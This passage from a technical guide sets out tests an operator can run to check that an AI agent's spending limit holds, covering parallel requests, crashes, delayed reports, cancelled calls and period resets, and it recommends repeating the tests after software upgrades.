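An operator can test a limit against a stand-in service that charges known amounts and keeps its own record. The operator should use that record to judge whether the limit held, because a lost update can leave the ledger looking correct. The operator should first check that permitted calls go through, because a limit that refuses every call would prevent overspending but be useless.

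| Test | What to do | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel requests | Leave a balance of $4 and send fifty $3 requests at once. Repeat with other balances, since a race may appear only at some of them. | With $4, the service carries out exactly one request. |
| A crash at each step | Stop the enforcement point after the reservation, after it sends the request, after the reply and during settlement. | After a restart, the service has carried out each purchase at most once, and the ledger plus open reservations cover everything it charged. |
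| A delayed report | Hold back all cost reports for a day while the agent keeps working. | With reservations, spending stays within the limit. Without them, it stays within the overshoot that the operator has calculated and accepted. |
| A cancelled call | Cancel 20 answers partway through. | The ledger charges or keeps reserved at least what the service bills for each one. |
| A period reset | Start a call just before the reset and let it finish afterwards. Then restart the software. | The call counts once, in the period that the rule specifies, and the restart doesn't restore money that the agent has already spent. |

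The operator should repeat these tests after every software upgrade. FutureSearch's billing failure, described earlier, began with an upgrade that changed how its gateway handled labels.
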